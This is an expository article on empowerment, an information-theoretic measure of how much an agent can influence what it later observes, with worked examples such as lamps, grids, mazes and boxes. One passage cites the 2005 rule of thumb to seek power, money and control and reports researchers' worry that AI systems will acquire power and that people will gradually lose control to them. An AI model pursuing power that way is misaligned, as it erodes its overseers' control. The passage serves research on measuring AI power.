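# Empowerment: measuring an agent's potential influence without naming a goal

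## What empowerment is and why a measure without goals was wanted

Empowerment uses information theory to measure, in bits, how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings, such as a bacterium, a robot, a chess program or a person. If nothing the agent does makes an observable difference, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two outcomes that it can tell apart, it has one bit, and each doubling of the number of outcomes it can reliably choose among adds another. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Many measures of ability or power start from a goal or a long list of goals, but the formula for empowerment doesn't explicitly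 include one.

### The trouble with averaging over goals

If we measure how much an agent can do by averaging how well it would do at many possible goals, the result depends on how we choose to weight those goals. Suppose a newcomer to a town might want a job or a flat. In one town, she has a 90% chance of getting the job if she tries for it and a 20% chance of getting the flat. In another, the chances are 40% and 60%. If the goals count equally, the first town scores higher, 0.55 to 0.50. If the flat counts three times as much as the job, the second town scores higher, 0.55 to 0.375.

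Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had to decide how to weight different goals when they proposed a measure of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, roughly those that a computer could simulate. Each environment has its own rule for reward, so an average over environments is also an average over goals. The environments can't all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them, so Legg and Hutter follow Occam's razor and give simpler ones more weight. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

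Program length depends on which universal machine runs the programs (roughly, on the choice of programming language). Changing the machine shifts the lengths by at most a constant, but it can change the intelligence score a great deal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the top score when it and the score use the same weights. The paper describes an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Putting nearly all of the score's weight on that environment brings AIXI's result as close to zero as one likes, while other agents score close to one. For any computable rule of behaviour, including "do nothing", some choice of weights brings its score very close to the maximum.

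These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. But nobody has a good test of naturalness. One could require a machine to have a short translation to and from some trusted reference machine, though someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

Legg and Hutter score agents, whereas empowerment mostly scores the situation an agent is in. The weighting problem also arises when scoring situations. POWER, for example, rates a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals, so it needs a distribution over those goals. Empowerment is meant to avoid choosing one by measuring how many different futures the agent can reliably bring about, regardless of which of them anybody would want. It is disputed whether this removes the choice of weights or only moves it somewhere less visible.

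### States, actions and a lamp

A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment. An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent. *Transition probabilities*, written p(s′ | s, a), give the chance that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions, which may involve chance. A *reward function* is the standard way to write down a goal. It assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent is meant to collect as much reward as it can. Empowerment is calculated from the states, actions and transition probabilities, without a reward function, and it does not depend on the policy the agent actually follows.

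Suppose a person at a panel with two buttons, ON and OFF, can see a lamp. The lamp might always match the button pressed, or it might stay dark because someone has cut the wires. The wiring might also be faulty, so that 10% of the time the lamp ends up in the wrong state, whichever button the person presses. Working out the score for the faulty panel takes four ideas from information theory.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

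H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The entropy of two outcomes with probabilities q and 1 − q is usually written h(q), and h(0.1) is 0.469 bits.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

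Suppose the person at the faulty panel tosses a fair coin to decide which button to press. The lamp is then lit half the time, so an onlooker who cannot see the buttons has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Seeing which button is pressed reduces this to 0.469 bits, which remain because of the 10% fault. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the mutual information between the button and the lamp.

*Relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives another route to the same number. It measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

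D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are the same. After ON, the chances of light and dark are 0.9 and 0.1, while averaged over both buttons they are 0.5 and 0.5. The relative entropy between these distributions is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.531 bits. OFF gives the same figure by symmetry, so the mutual information, which is the average over the two buttons, is also 0.531 bits.

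But the coin toss was an arbitrary choice. If the person presses ON 80% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.358 bits. If she always presses ON, it falls to zero, because her choice is known in advance. A *channel* is a table that gives the probability of each output for each input. Its *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can reach, which is also the highest rate at which a sender can reliably get information through it despite the noise. For the faulty panel, even odds are the best choice, so the capacity is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits.

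| Panel | Chance of light after ON | Chance of light after OFF | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Wires cut, lamp stays dark | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 10% | 0.531 bits |
| Lamp flickers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Labels on the buttons swapped | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

A fault rate of 10% reduces empowerment from one bit to just over half a bit. The flickering lamp is completely unpredictable but scores zero because the buttons don't affect it. The panel with swapped labels scores a full bit because anyone who knows about the swap can press OFF to turn the lamp on.

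### The formula

To get from channel capacity to empowerment, treat the agent as a sender, its later situation as the receiver, and the world in between as a noisy line. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here p(a) is a distribution over actions, and the s behind the bar fixes the starting point. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) has the same thing written out as an average of relative entropies. With sums for a finite world and logarithms to base 2, so that the answer comes in bits, it reads

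E(s) = max over p(a) of Σₐ p(a) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)]

where p(s′ | s) is the blend of outcomes that results when the agent draws its action from p(a). If every action leads to the same next state, or to the same spread of next states, the fraction is 1 throughout, its logarithm is 0, and the agent has no empowerment.

Capacity can differ depending on whether it is calculated separately for each starting state. Suppose the labels on the panel are right on half of all days and swapped on the other half. If all the days are pooled, ON and OFF each light the lamp half the time, so the capacity is zero. If each kind of day is treated separately, the capacity is 1 bit for both. For this reason, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey with the same title as the 2005 paper, distinguish the pooled quantity from the state-dependent one. The formula above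 gives the state-dependent quantity.

The 2005 version by Klyubin and colleagues uses a sequence of n actions instead of the single action A, and the agent's own sensor reading n steps later instead of S′, so anyone who applies it must choose a sensor and a horizon n.

### What the agent could do, whatever it does

The maximum in the formula makes empowerment depend on what an agent could do, rather than on what it usually does. Suppose a person sits under the lit lamp all evening and never touches the panel. The mutual information between her actions and the lamp's behavior is zero, even though she could turn it off whenever she liked. That figure depends on both her habits and the wiring, and taking the maximum removes the effect of her habits. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, mutual information depends on both the channel and how the sender chooses inputs, while capacity depends on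 the channel alone. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining that the agent's controller is removed and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

The table of probabilities has to record what the actions cause. If people tend to press ON at dusk, and a timer lights the lamp at dusk, the lamp will tend to light when the button is pressed, even if the wires between them are cut. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, which means they set the action independently of everything else and see what follows.

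*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which still starts from the 2005 definition, calls the distribution that attains the maximum a "probing policy". Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe it as a device for scoring the state and warn against reading it as a model of what a person will do. At the panel, it amounts to a coin toss between ON and OFF, which is not how a person would normally control a light.

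The 2005 papers may have caused some confusion on this point, since both describe the maximising distribution as one that the agent "should follow" to inject as much information as possible into its own sensor. That advice suits an agent that wants to send signals. An agent that seeks empowerment instead heads for states where the score is high, and once there it may leave most of its options unused.

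### The complaint about utility functions

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, writing two years before Legg and Hutter, had a more practical complaint. People who build adaptive systems usually supply a utility function, a rule for which situations the system should prefer (a reward function does the same job). Somebody has to design that function and adjust it case by case, translating each new task and system into its terms.

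Homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature or sugar levels steady, is one general way organisms manage without a designer, but which variables they regulate, and how, differs between phyla. Natural selection works through deaths in finite, often small populations, and Klyubin and colleagues doubted that this provided enough feedback for a species to learn what to do in every situation. They conjectured that there is a utility function that is both local and universal. It is local in that an individual can use it without global knowledge of the world or an endless record of past experience, and universal in that it applies to all species while adapting to each one's body and niche. Such a function would help individuals survive and so speed up evolution.

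Their examples are the sugar concentration around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. They interpret these seemingly different goods as sources of options. More sugar means a longer life for the bacterium and more places where it might reproduce, higher rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money lets a person do more things. They also took the idea of *mobility*, the number of moves open to a player, from board games. Othello strategy had advanced greatly with the discovery that the player with more moves is better off, other things being equal.

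Klyubin and colleagues wanted something close to a count of an agent's available moves. But counting goes wrong when different actions have the same result, or when one action has different results on different occasions. As they put it in their other paper, an agent with a hundred actions and only one perceptible outcome has no control over anything. Channel capacity handles both problems. They also borrowed from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see a place in terms of what they can perceive and do there. This led the researchers to count only influence that the agent's own senses can register.

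This is at most suggestive evidence for a universal drive. Nearly anything an animal values can be described as giving it more options, and sugar matters to a bacterium mainly as food. Eight years later, Salge and colleagues still wrote that research on empowerment did not conclusively support any of its main hypotheses. They conveyed the intuition more clearly by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even with no bottle in sight and without working out how their lives would go with or without the corkscrew. Salge and colleagues attribute this answer to a general preference for being prepared, and they offer empowerment as a way to quantify preparedness.

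In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues recommended that anyone who does not know what to do should, as a rule of thumb, choose whatever leads to higher status and more power, money and control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worry that AI systems will behave in just this way, because optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives. They also worry that people will lose control gradually, through many small, unremarkable transfers to AI systems. Noticing these developments requires measuring the power of AI systems in the first case and of people in the second.

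### What "universal" claims

Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment "universal", a word that covers several claims of quite different strength. The central claim is that the measure does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of any action or state. Their companion paper adds that nobody has to assign meaning to the states of the sensors and actuators from outside, and calls this the measure's "greatest power". For example, renaming the buttons on the panel, or calling light dark and dark light, does not change the capacity.

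They also claim that the definition applies to any agent, whatever its body and surroundings. This is true almost by construction, since any table of probabilities from actions to later observations has a channel capacity, but somebody still has to supply the table. By 2008, Klyubin and colleagues were careful to say that the calculation is the same in every case once the system, the agent, its sensors and actuators, their resolution and a time horizon are given. Salge and colleagues refer to "minor niche-dependent parameters" that may vary. These may not be minor, because whoever decides which outcomes a sensor can tell apart may already have decided which differences matter.

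The boldest claim Klyubin and colleagues make in *Keep Your Options Open* is that a universal utility should be relevant to a wide range of scenarios, species and ecological niches. Whether empowerment is that widely relevant is an empirical question, and the answer could be no even if the formula always returns a number. They supply a counterexample themselves. In their simulation of a cart with a hinged pole, an agent that seeks empowerment keeps the pole upright, but someone might want the pole to drop to the right. They reply that the agent can easily let an upright pole fall but cannot raise a fallen one. They therefore make the weaker claim that a highly empowered state need not suit any particular goal, but is a good guess at where to be before the goal is known.

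## Choosing the actions, outcomes and time horizon

Suppose a walker on an endless grid of squares can move north, east, south or west at each step, or stay where she is. In four steps she can reach any of 41 squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 41, or 5.36 bits. If her route counts as well as her destination, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible outcomes, and her empowerment is 9.29 bits. If she learns about the world only through a sensor with 20 possible readings, her empowerment is at most log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The grid and her possible moves are the same in all three cases, but the figures differ because empowerment is the capacity of a channel, and there are several reasonable ways to define that channel.

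### Single actions, scripts and policies

A single action is the simplest input, and it is enough when effects are immediate, as with the lamp. But we learn little from it about someone who needs four steps to reach a door. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat a sequence of n actions as one input, so ten presses on a two-button panel make 1,024 possible inputs. The maximum is over distributions on whole sequences, so the probing distribution can favour "north four times" without also favouring "north, then back south".

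This is the *open-loop* form of empowerment, in which the agent fixes the sequence in advance and carries it out without observing what happens along the way. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, call such sequences "action scripts". They say that scripts have worked well in a wide variety of cases, but that using them underestimates an agent's control when something unexpected happens that the agent could have responded to.

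The panel with the swapped labels shows how large the error can be. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the labels are right or swapped, and a small sign shows the result before the person presses a button. We want her empowerment before the toss. A script fixes her button press in advance, so the capacity from scripts to the lamp is zero, as in the earlier calculation that pooled both kinds of day. But if she reads the sign first, she can choose whether the lamp is on or off, so her empowerment is one bit.

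*Closed-loop* empowerment allows for this by letting later actions depend on what the agent has observed. Tiomkin and colleagues propose a version called *process empowerment*, in which the agent's influence depends on its choice among whole policies, such as "light the lamp, whatever the sign says", instead of among scripts. They expect the biggest differences where noise can push the agent somewhere it can't get back from, because a script can't correct for a disturbance such as a gust of wind. They tested this on a windy bridge, in a noisy hallway with obstacles, and in a race where an opponent sometimes works against the agent, and they report that process empowerment was the more robust guide to behavior. They designed these small, discrete worlds to bring out the difference, so the tests show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Where nothing is random, process empowerment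 equals the open-loop value, because an agent that can predict everything gains no information from observing.

Scripts are much easier to handle than policies. With two buttons, two possible observations and three steps, there are 8 scripts but 128 deterministic policies, because a policy must specify an action for each sequence of observations the agent might have seen. With ten steps, there are 1,024 scripts and 2¹⁰²³ policies. Open loop is a sensible choice in a nearly deterministic world, but a poor one if the score collapses under added noise that an agent could easily correct by observing and responding.

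### Why mutual information misleads once actions respond

Letting the agent react creates a new problem, because its actions and the outcomes can then share information even when it has no influence. Take the lamp that flickers at random and ignores the buttons. A person presses ON, sees what the lamp does, and then presses the matching button. Her second press reveals the lamp's first state, so her two presses and the lamp's two states share one bit of mutual information. That bit comes entirely from the lamp's influence on her.

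*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only the flow from actions to observations. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give it as

I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

For each step i, the formula adds the information that the actions so far give about the new observation, beyond what the earlier observations already gave. For the flickering lamp, both terms are zero. The one bit of mutual information flows the other way, from the first observation to the second action. By a conservation law, the mutual information between the two sequences equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations back to actions. The two measures are therefore equal only when no information flows from observations to actions, which is why ordinary mutual information is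 safe for scripts.

A simple check is to disconnect the actions in the simulation, so that they have no effect, and let the agent keep reacting. If the empowerment score stays above zero, it includes the agent's reactions.

As Abel and colleagues describe it, Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 definition of closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy can achieve. This definition lets the agent react to what it observes, and it also takes the whole sequence of observations as the output, whereas Klyubin and colleagues use only the last one. On the walker's grid, where she has nothing to react to, Capdepuy's definition gives 9.29 bits instead of 5.36. So the extra bits in a closed-loop score don't necessarily come from the ability to react.

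Abel and colleagues call the backward flow the agent's *plasticity*, or how much its observations shape what it does. They show that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, with agent and environment swapping roles. They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. The conservation law suggests why. Ten presses of a two-button panel carry at most ten bits, and the person's influence on the lamp and the lamp's influence on the person can't add up to more than that.

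Ordinary directed information only works for two sequences of equal length that both start at the first time step. Abel and colleagues' *generalized directed information* works for any two stretches of time, such as Monday's actions and Friday's outcomes. It conditions on what happened before those stretches, so it doesn't attribute to Monday's actions something Sunday's actions caused.

### What counts as an outcome

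In a simulation, the easiest output to use is the full state of the world. It doesn't depend on how good the agent's senses are, but it counts differences the agent could never notice. Klyubin and colleagues use the agent's own sensors instead, and one of their 2008 experiments shows how much empowerment depends on the sensor.

In one experiment, an agent with the walker's five moves was placed on an endless grid with a source at the centre, whose signal weakens with the square of the distance. The agent's sensor is a set of detectors at fixed positions around it, and it reports only which detector receives the strongest signal. A program that imitates evolution added and removed detectors at random and kept the designs that scored highest on four-step empowerment minus a small penalty per detector. Each design could have up to 20 detectors, all within a 21-by-21-cell square centred on the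 agent.

For agents that started up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact blobs that registered the source's rough position, including its distance. From 12 cells outwards, the best sensors were thin arcs that registered only its direction, presumably because a detector could sit no more than ten cells from the agent in any row or column, so distant sources were out of range. Arcs also evolved near the source, but they scored lower there than blobs. The score depends on the starting cell and the sensor because the output is the sensor's reading. If the output were the agent's full position, the score would be 5.36 bits for every cell and every sensor.

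Using the agent's own sensors makes sense if the score is meant to guide the agent, since it can't use influence it doesn't perceive. It makes less sense if we want to know what the agent could do to other people. A blindfolded person at the panel has zero empowerment when measured by her own senses, though she can still turn off everybody's light.

A third option is to measure only a few components of the state. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes empowerment as a combination of variety and control, which helps to show that the components to avoid are those the agent affects trivially. Adding the weather to the output doesn't change the score if the weather is unconnected to the agent and the other outcomes, because both terms of H(O) − H(O | A) grow by the same amount.

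Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, encountered this in a small maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the agent cannot leave an arm once it enters. The cue shows which side the cheese is on. At the start, left and right both lead to cheese or shock with equal odds, so they count as a single action and the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. After it visits the cue, its three actions have three different results, so it has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In either arm it has 0 bits.

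These results depend on a reduced list of four observations. The standard software version of the maze also reports the agent's position, and its full list has 24 observations. With that list, every action leads to observations that no other action could produce, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start and the cue can't raise it. When empowerment is at its maximum everywhere, the output probably includes something trivial. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the components that the agent has preferences about. This would solve the problem, but it would make the measure depend on preferences, which it was meant to avoid.

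The remaining decision is whether to count end states or whole trajectories. Counting end states misses anything that comes and goes, such as a message that someone flashes with the lamp before leaving it dark. Counting trajectories includes the message, but it can amount to little more than counting the actions themselves. On the open grid, each of the 625 scripts traces a different path, and in any world where each action has its own visible effect, the score is n times log₂ of the number of actions, wherever the agent stands. Alexander Turner and co-authors, who proposed POWER, base counterexamples to empowerment on this choice and on the horizon.

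### Resolution

Suppose a carriage on a one-metre rail stops exactly where a dial is set. Measured to the nearest centimetre, it has about 100 possible positions, which gives a capacity of 6.64 bits. Measured to the nearest millimetre, it has about 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Each further decimal place adds 3.32 bits, and in a continuous world without noise the precision has no limit, so the capacity is infinite.

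To get a finite number, somebody has to say how far apart two outcomes must be before they count as different. If Q_δ is a rule that sorts outcomes into bins of width δ, the resolution-limited empowerment is

E_δ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Q_δ(S′) | s)

The alternative is to blur the outcome with random noise Z of a stated size σ:

E_σ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ + Z | s)

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) offers the same two options, bins or noise, for a related measure of how much an agent has learned about its environment. Bins are easy to understand, but their edges are arbitrary. Two nearly identical positions count as different if an edge falls between them, even though positions at opposite ends of a single bin count as the same.

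Adding noise avoids the edges but requires a limit on the strength of actions, because an agent with unlimited strength could always spread its outcomes far enough apart to overcome the noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses both noise and a power limit. For a single action whose effect is proportional to its strength, with power limit P, gain g and bell-shaped noise of standard deviation σ, its formula for capacity reduces to ½ log₂(1 + g²P/σ²). If g²P/σ² is 15, the capacity is 2 bits. Halving σ raises it to 2.97 bits, although the agent is no stronger.

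Changing the resolution can also reverse which of two systems has more empowerment. Suppose a lift can stop at three floors, three metres apart. With bins of one centimetre, the carriage has 6.64 bits and the lift has 1.58. With bins of one metre, the whole rail fits into one bin, so the carriage has 0 bits while the lift still has 1.58. If an outcome has several components, such as position and angle, each needs its own resolution, and together these resolutions determine how much turning counts as equal to a given amount of movement.

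In one experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a desk and had it tilt its head to a random angle every two seconds. An infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. They recorded 1,000 tilts and sorted the angles and distances into 2 to 15 bins each. The empowerment calculated from this one recording ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on the numbers of bins.

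Finer bins also need more data. With 15 bins for each variable, the AIBO's 1,000 readings are spread over 225 combinations, an average of fewer than five each, and chance gaps in the table look like influence. Anyone who reports a value can guard against both problems by repeating the calculation with δ halved and doubled. The number of bits will change, but if the ranking of the states changes too, the ranking reflects the choice of resolution as much as the states themselves.

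### The horizon

Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of their model. In their example, a predator chasing prey uses up energy and time, which lowers its empowerment over the next few moments and makes the hunt look like a mistake if the horizon is short. But a meal prolongs the predator's life and so raises its empowerment over a longer period.

A corridor of ten cells illustrates the effect of different horizons. Cell 1 is a dead end, and cell 10 opens into the middle of one side of a hall of five by five cells. The agent has the walker's five moves and nothing is random, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

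| Horizon | Dead end (cell 1) | Middle of the corridor (cell 5) | Near the hall (cell 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 6 steps | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits | 27 cells, 4.75 bits |
| 16 steps | 35 cells, 5.13 bits | 35 cells, 5.13 bits | 35 cells, 5.13 bits |

With a horizon of two steps, the dead end scores lower, but the hall doesn't affect the score of an agent two cells away from it. With six steps, the three positions have clearly different scores. With sixteen, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so all the cells score the same.

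A long horizon is still useful for finding losses that can't be undone, though a short one is better for telling apart places that the agent can move between freely. If a door locked behind the agent when it entered the last three cells, the dead end would score 1.58 bits at two, sixteen or a thousand steps, while the scores of the cells outside would keep rising.

Scores at different horizons aren't directly comparable. On the open grid, going from four steps to eight raises the number of reachable squares from 41 to 145 and the score from 5.36 to 7.18 bits. As Klyubin and colleagues note, the score grows only logarithmically in such a world, and a jump indicates that something new has come within reach, such as an object the agent can move. Calculating the score at several horizons and looking for jumps is therefore more informative than calculating it at one.

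### Other agents

Many staircase lights have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one changes the light. Suppose a woman at the bottom and her neighbour at the top decide at the same moment whether to flip their switches. If he never flips his, she has one bit of empowerment. If he flips it 10% of the time, she has 0.531 bits, the same as the person at the faulty panel, and if he decides by tossing a coin, she has zero.

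The calculation treats the neighbour as part of the wiring. If b stands for his action and π(b | s) for the probability that he takes it, the channel is

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

so her score depends on what we assume about him. The order of moves matters as well. If he tosses his coin first and she can see the light before she acts, a closed-loop calculation gives her the full bit. If he moves last and always wants darkness, she has nothing.

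One can assume the worst case for π, or estimate it from how the other agents have behaved, which is reasonable as long as they won't change their behavior in response. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent treats the others' actions as noise, and the probing distributions must be in equilibrium, so that no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing its distribution alone. This equilibrium describes agents that are all probing, though nobody expects them to behave that way. When the agents then choose what to do, each one instead assumes that the others do nothing.

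The paper's simulations show how much other agents affect an agent's empowerment. In one, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two motorised pendulums, and each agent's output is its own angle. When both agents seek their own empowerment and one motor is much stronger, the stronger agent tends to hold its pendulum upright and hold the other one back. If the right-hand agent instead acts to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum can get upright even with motors that would otherwise be too weak. In another simulation, 125 agents fly in a flock and tend to copy their neighbours' headings. As the flock lines up, the agents' average empowerment over their own headings falls steadily. If each agent seeks its own empowerment, the average stays much higher and the flock splits into two streams flying in opposite directions.

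### The true channel or the agent's beliefs

Suppose the panel works but the person in front of it believes someone has cut the wires. Wilson and colleagues would say her *objective empowerment*, calculated from the true probabilities, is one bit, while her *subjective empowerment*, calculated from her beliefs, is zero. If the wires really are cut but she trusts the panel, her objective empowerment is zero and her subjective empowerment is one bit. The objective value is the one to use for measuring what an agent could do, though the agent itself can only be guided by the subjective value.

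Klyubin and colleagues had earlier used "objective" and "subjective" for a different distinction. Their objective version starts from the full state of the world, and their subjective version starts only from what the agent's sensors have told it. The difference matters in the maze with the cheese. At the start, the agent's beliefs about the odds are correct, so both values are 1 bit under Wilson and colleagues' definitions. But Klyubin and colleagues' objective version starts from a state that includes the cheese's location, so left, right and the cue have three different results, and the value is 1.58 bits.

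*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) shows how to calculate empowerment from a model that the agent learns from experience. Suppose the person at the panel thinks it equally likely that the labels are right or swapped. Averaging over her beliefs again gives her 0 bits, which fairly describes what she can do on purpose now. The paper also describes drawing one model at random from the agent's beliefs and treating it as true. This would give her 1 bit whichever model was drawn, which is the empowerment she will have once she has pressed a button and seen the result.

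The robot dog learned something similar from its own data. Klyubin and colleagues repeatedly put a book in front of it for 100 tilts and then took it away. Including the book's presence in the calculation raised the range of empowerment values to 0.61 to 2.15 bits, because the effect of a tilt on the distance reading depends on whether the book is there. They then searched for a two-state memory, updated only from the robot's own actions and readings, that would maximize its empowerment. Where the book made a significant difference, the best memories tended to recover most of the gain by, in effect, keeping track of the book.

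Wilson and colleagues also define an *actual empowerment*, which allows only the actions the agent would choose given its preferences. An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then takes the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout. The score therefore depends on the agent's habits again, which taking the maximum was supposed to prevent.

### What to report

Takahashi and Hayashi want to compare machines by how many bits they achieve per joule of energy. They argue that such comparisons mean something only if everyone states where the system ends, what resolution or noise applies, how long the horizon is and how the system resets, and which costs count. A report of an empowerment value should state:

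- the starting state, or the distribution over starting states if the value pools several of them;
- the available actions, any limit on their strength or cost, and whether they are single actions, scripts or policies that can react;
- the variables that count as the outcome, whose sensors register them, and whether the end state or the whole trajectory counts;
- the bin width or noise level for each variable;
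- the number of steps in the horizon and how long a step lasts;
- what the other agents do, and whether the agent can see it before acting;
- whether the probabilities are the true ones or the agent's beliefs, and what the agent knows at the start;
- the method of calculation, its likely error, and whether the units are bits or nats (the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to 1.44 bits).

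## Calculating empowerment exactly in a small world

If nothing in a world is random, finding an agent's empowerment only takes counting. Each script of actions has a single outcome, so anyone who knows the script also knows the outcome, and H(S′ | A) is zero. That leaves H(S′), the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the script. It is largest when all the outcomes within reach are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by picking one script for each outcome and giving those scripts equal weight. If N is the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach, then, as Salge and colleagues show,

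E(s) = log₂ N

The figures for the walker on the grid came from this rule, which counts each outcome once, however many scripts lead to it. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all scripts with the same effect as one "meta-action".

Weighting all the scripts equally would underestimate the walker's empowerment. Of her 625 four-step scripts, 61 bring her back to where she started, and only one takes her to the square four steps north. If she picked a script at random, the mutual information between her script and her final position would be 4.72 bits, but her empowerment is 5.36 bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) points out that equal weights almost never attain the capacity.

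The error can be much larger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. It has two outcomes to choose from, so its empowerment is one bit, but with equal weights the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. In another of their examples, an agent can either avoid a trap or fall into it for good. Its empowerment is one bit at every horizon they try, but with equal weights the mutual information drops from one bit at one step to about 0.2 bits at five, because most of the 32 five-step scripts end in the trap.

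### A maze and a box

In one of their 2005 papers, Klyubin and colleagues apply the counting rule to a ten-by-ten maze with walls between some cells. The agent has the walker's five moves, stays put if it runs into a wall, and senses its exact position. The table compares the lowest and highest scores in the maze with the score on an open grid.

| Horizon | Lowest in the maze | Highest in the maze | Open grid |
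|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) | 5.93 bits (61 cells) |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) | 7.79 bits (221 cells) |

With a horizon of one step, an agent in a dead end can only stay or go back. At two steps, the best-placed cells still have as much empowerment as any cell on an open grid, but by five steps the walls reduce empowerment in every cell.

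Klyubin and colleagues compared these scores with the average length of the shortest path from each cell to all the others. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be close to the rest of the maze. A general correlation would be useful because average distance depends on the whole maze, while empowerment depends only on what is within the horizon. But ten steps from the best cells reach 85 of the 100 cells, so the calculation already covers most of the maze. Salge and colleagues report that Anthony and colleagues (2008) found a similar correlation in a world with a box to push and in random networks, and that it broke down when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. In 2013, nobody had worked out which kinds of world would show the correlation.

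In the other experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an endless grid and calculated five-step empowerment for starting cells all around it. The box was either fixed and blocked the agent, or pushable and moved ahead of it. The sensor reported either the agent's position alone or the positions of both the agent and the box.

| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports the agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
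| Sensor reports the agent and the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

Without a box, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits. With a fixed box next to it, the agent can reach only 58 cells, which gives 5.86 bits. It loses the box's own cell and the two farthest cells directly behind the box, which it can no longer reach in five steps. Sensing the fixed box doesn't change the agent's empowerment, because the box never moves.

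A pushable box doesn't block the agent, so if the agent can't sense the box, the agent's score is the same as if there were no box. If the agent can sense it, each outcome combines the final positions of the agent and the box. Two routes to the same cell then lead to different outcomes if they leave the box in different places, which raises the score by as much as 1.86 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues stress that they did not have to build anything about the box into the formula. The same calculation gave nearby cells lower empowerment when the box was fixed and higher empowerment when it was pushable and visible. The researchers believe that empowerment identifies "intuitively interesting places". But if the output leaves out the box's position, cells next to a pushable box have no more empowerment than any others.

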